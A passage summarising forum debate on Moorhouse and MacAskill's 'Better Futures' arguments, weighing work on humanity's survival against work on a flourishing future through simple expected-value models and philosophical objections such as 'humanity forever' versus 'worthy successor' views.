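The model also shrinks the earlier 36-to-1 comparison, which was about solving each problem completely. Write S for the chance of survival and F for the chance of a mostly-great future given survival, and suppose the same effort shifts the log-odds of either one equally. The ratio of the benefit of working on F to the benefit of working on S is then

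S × F(1 − F) ÷ [F × S(1 − S)] = (1 − F)/(1 − S).

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Halving it to allow for the uncertainty leaves about 2.25. But the result depends on how likely humanity is to survive. If S is only 50%, the ratio is 1.8, and halving it gives 0.9, which puts survival slightly ahead.

The assumption of equal effort matters just as much. If people know ten times as much about how to prevent a pandemic as about how to improve the values of a distant civilisation, work on survival is easily the better choice. A commenter on the forum version of *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* objected that the possible outcomes fall into more distinct clusters than the model suggests. Humanity might stagnate, stay on Earth for a billion years, use all of the Sun's energy, or settle one galaxy or many. These futures could differ in scale by dozens of orders of magnitude,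 which a single probability of success doesn't capture.

Moorhouse is cautious about the numbers too, and thinks particular projects deserve more attention than such abstract categories. Despite these doubts, when two factors multiply, people working on one should still plan as if the other will go well. Suppose one safety project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in worlds where the future would be worth 0.01, and another adds one point in equally likely worlds where it would be worth 0.5. The second project saves fewer worlds but adds 25 times as much value.

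### Objections to aiming for the best

The reader who compared society to a drifting ship drew a more radical conclusion in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. The reader argued that, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account, people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it, whereas people who work on improving society will at least have made life better along the way.

Moorhouse replied that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future. A plan to centralise power and hope that the ruler chooses well might raise that chance but still be worse on average than a more modest plan. He sees aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. He added that the action with the highest expected value isn't necessarily the right one, especially if it relies on a slim chance of enormous success.

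The choice between improving an ordinary future and making a great one more likely depends on how good the ordinary future is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great future worth 1, and otherwise an ordinary future worth 0.01. Doubling the value of the ordinary future adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the expected value, and raising the chance of the great one by one percentage point adds 0.0099, so the two are almost equally good. On an easygoing view, the ordinary future might be worth 0.5. Making it 10% better would then add 0.045, while raising the chance of the great future by one percentage point would add only 0.005.

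Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will imply similar actions in practice, such as preventing anyone from concentrating power. The reader replied with a warning from the philosopher Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Giving digital minds full rights might be such a case, because it could be essential to the best future but leave humans quickly outnumbered and worse off by their own standards.

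Other critics would object to the kind of future being aimed for. Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must carry on recognisably human values. To people who hold this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty, even if those successors reflected carefully and did nothing that humans would find offensive. Moorhouse contrasts this view with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", on which a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Both sides want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree deeply about what should come afterwards.

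The disagreement came up in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where a reader quoted an exchange between the economist Tyler Cowen and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. Cowen imagined aliens who might do away with humanity and be happier on Earth than humans could be, and said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on their side. Singer replied that he would. One commenter found this chilling. Another thought such reactions come from a misplaced feeling that humans have special status.

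If human values matter in this special way, the target is narrow for a different reason, since even a blissful and wise civilisation could miss it. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might still be able to trade. For instance, people who want humanity to continue could keep the Solar System, while others created its successors elsewhere. But this wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the whole future should belong to humans.

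Another participant in the thread argued that future people will probably be so different from us that we should expect their world to be neither good nor bad on balance. Moorhouse answered with four positions on which someone could still expect a great future:

- You want whatever is truly valuable, and you trust the processes that guide the future to converge on it.
- You want what you would value after ideal reflection, and you expect those processes to resemble your own reflection closely enough.
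- You want roughly what you want now, but only in your own part of the universe. You are confident of getting it, and of the rest of the universe avoiding anything you find morally repugnant.
- You want things that cost other groups little to provide, and they want things that cost you little, so you expect to get a great future by trade.

He thinks these positions are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless. The last two don't require strangers to share your values, but the third is still vulnerable to anyone who creates what you find repugnant, however far away, and the fourth fails if other groups come to want the same resources as you.
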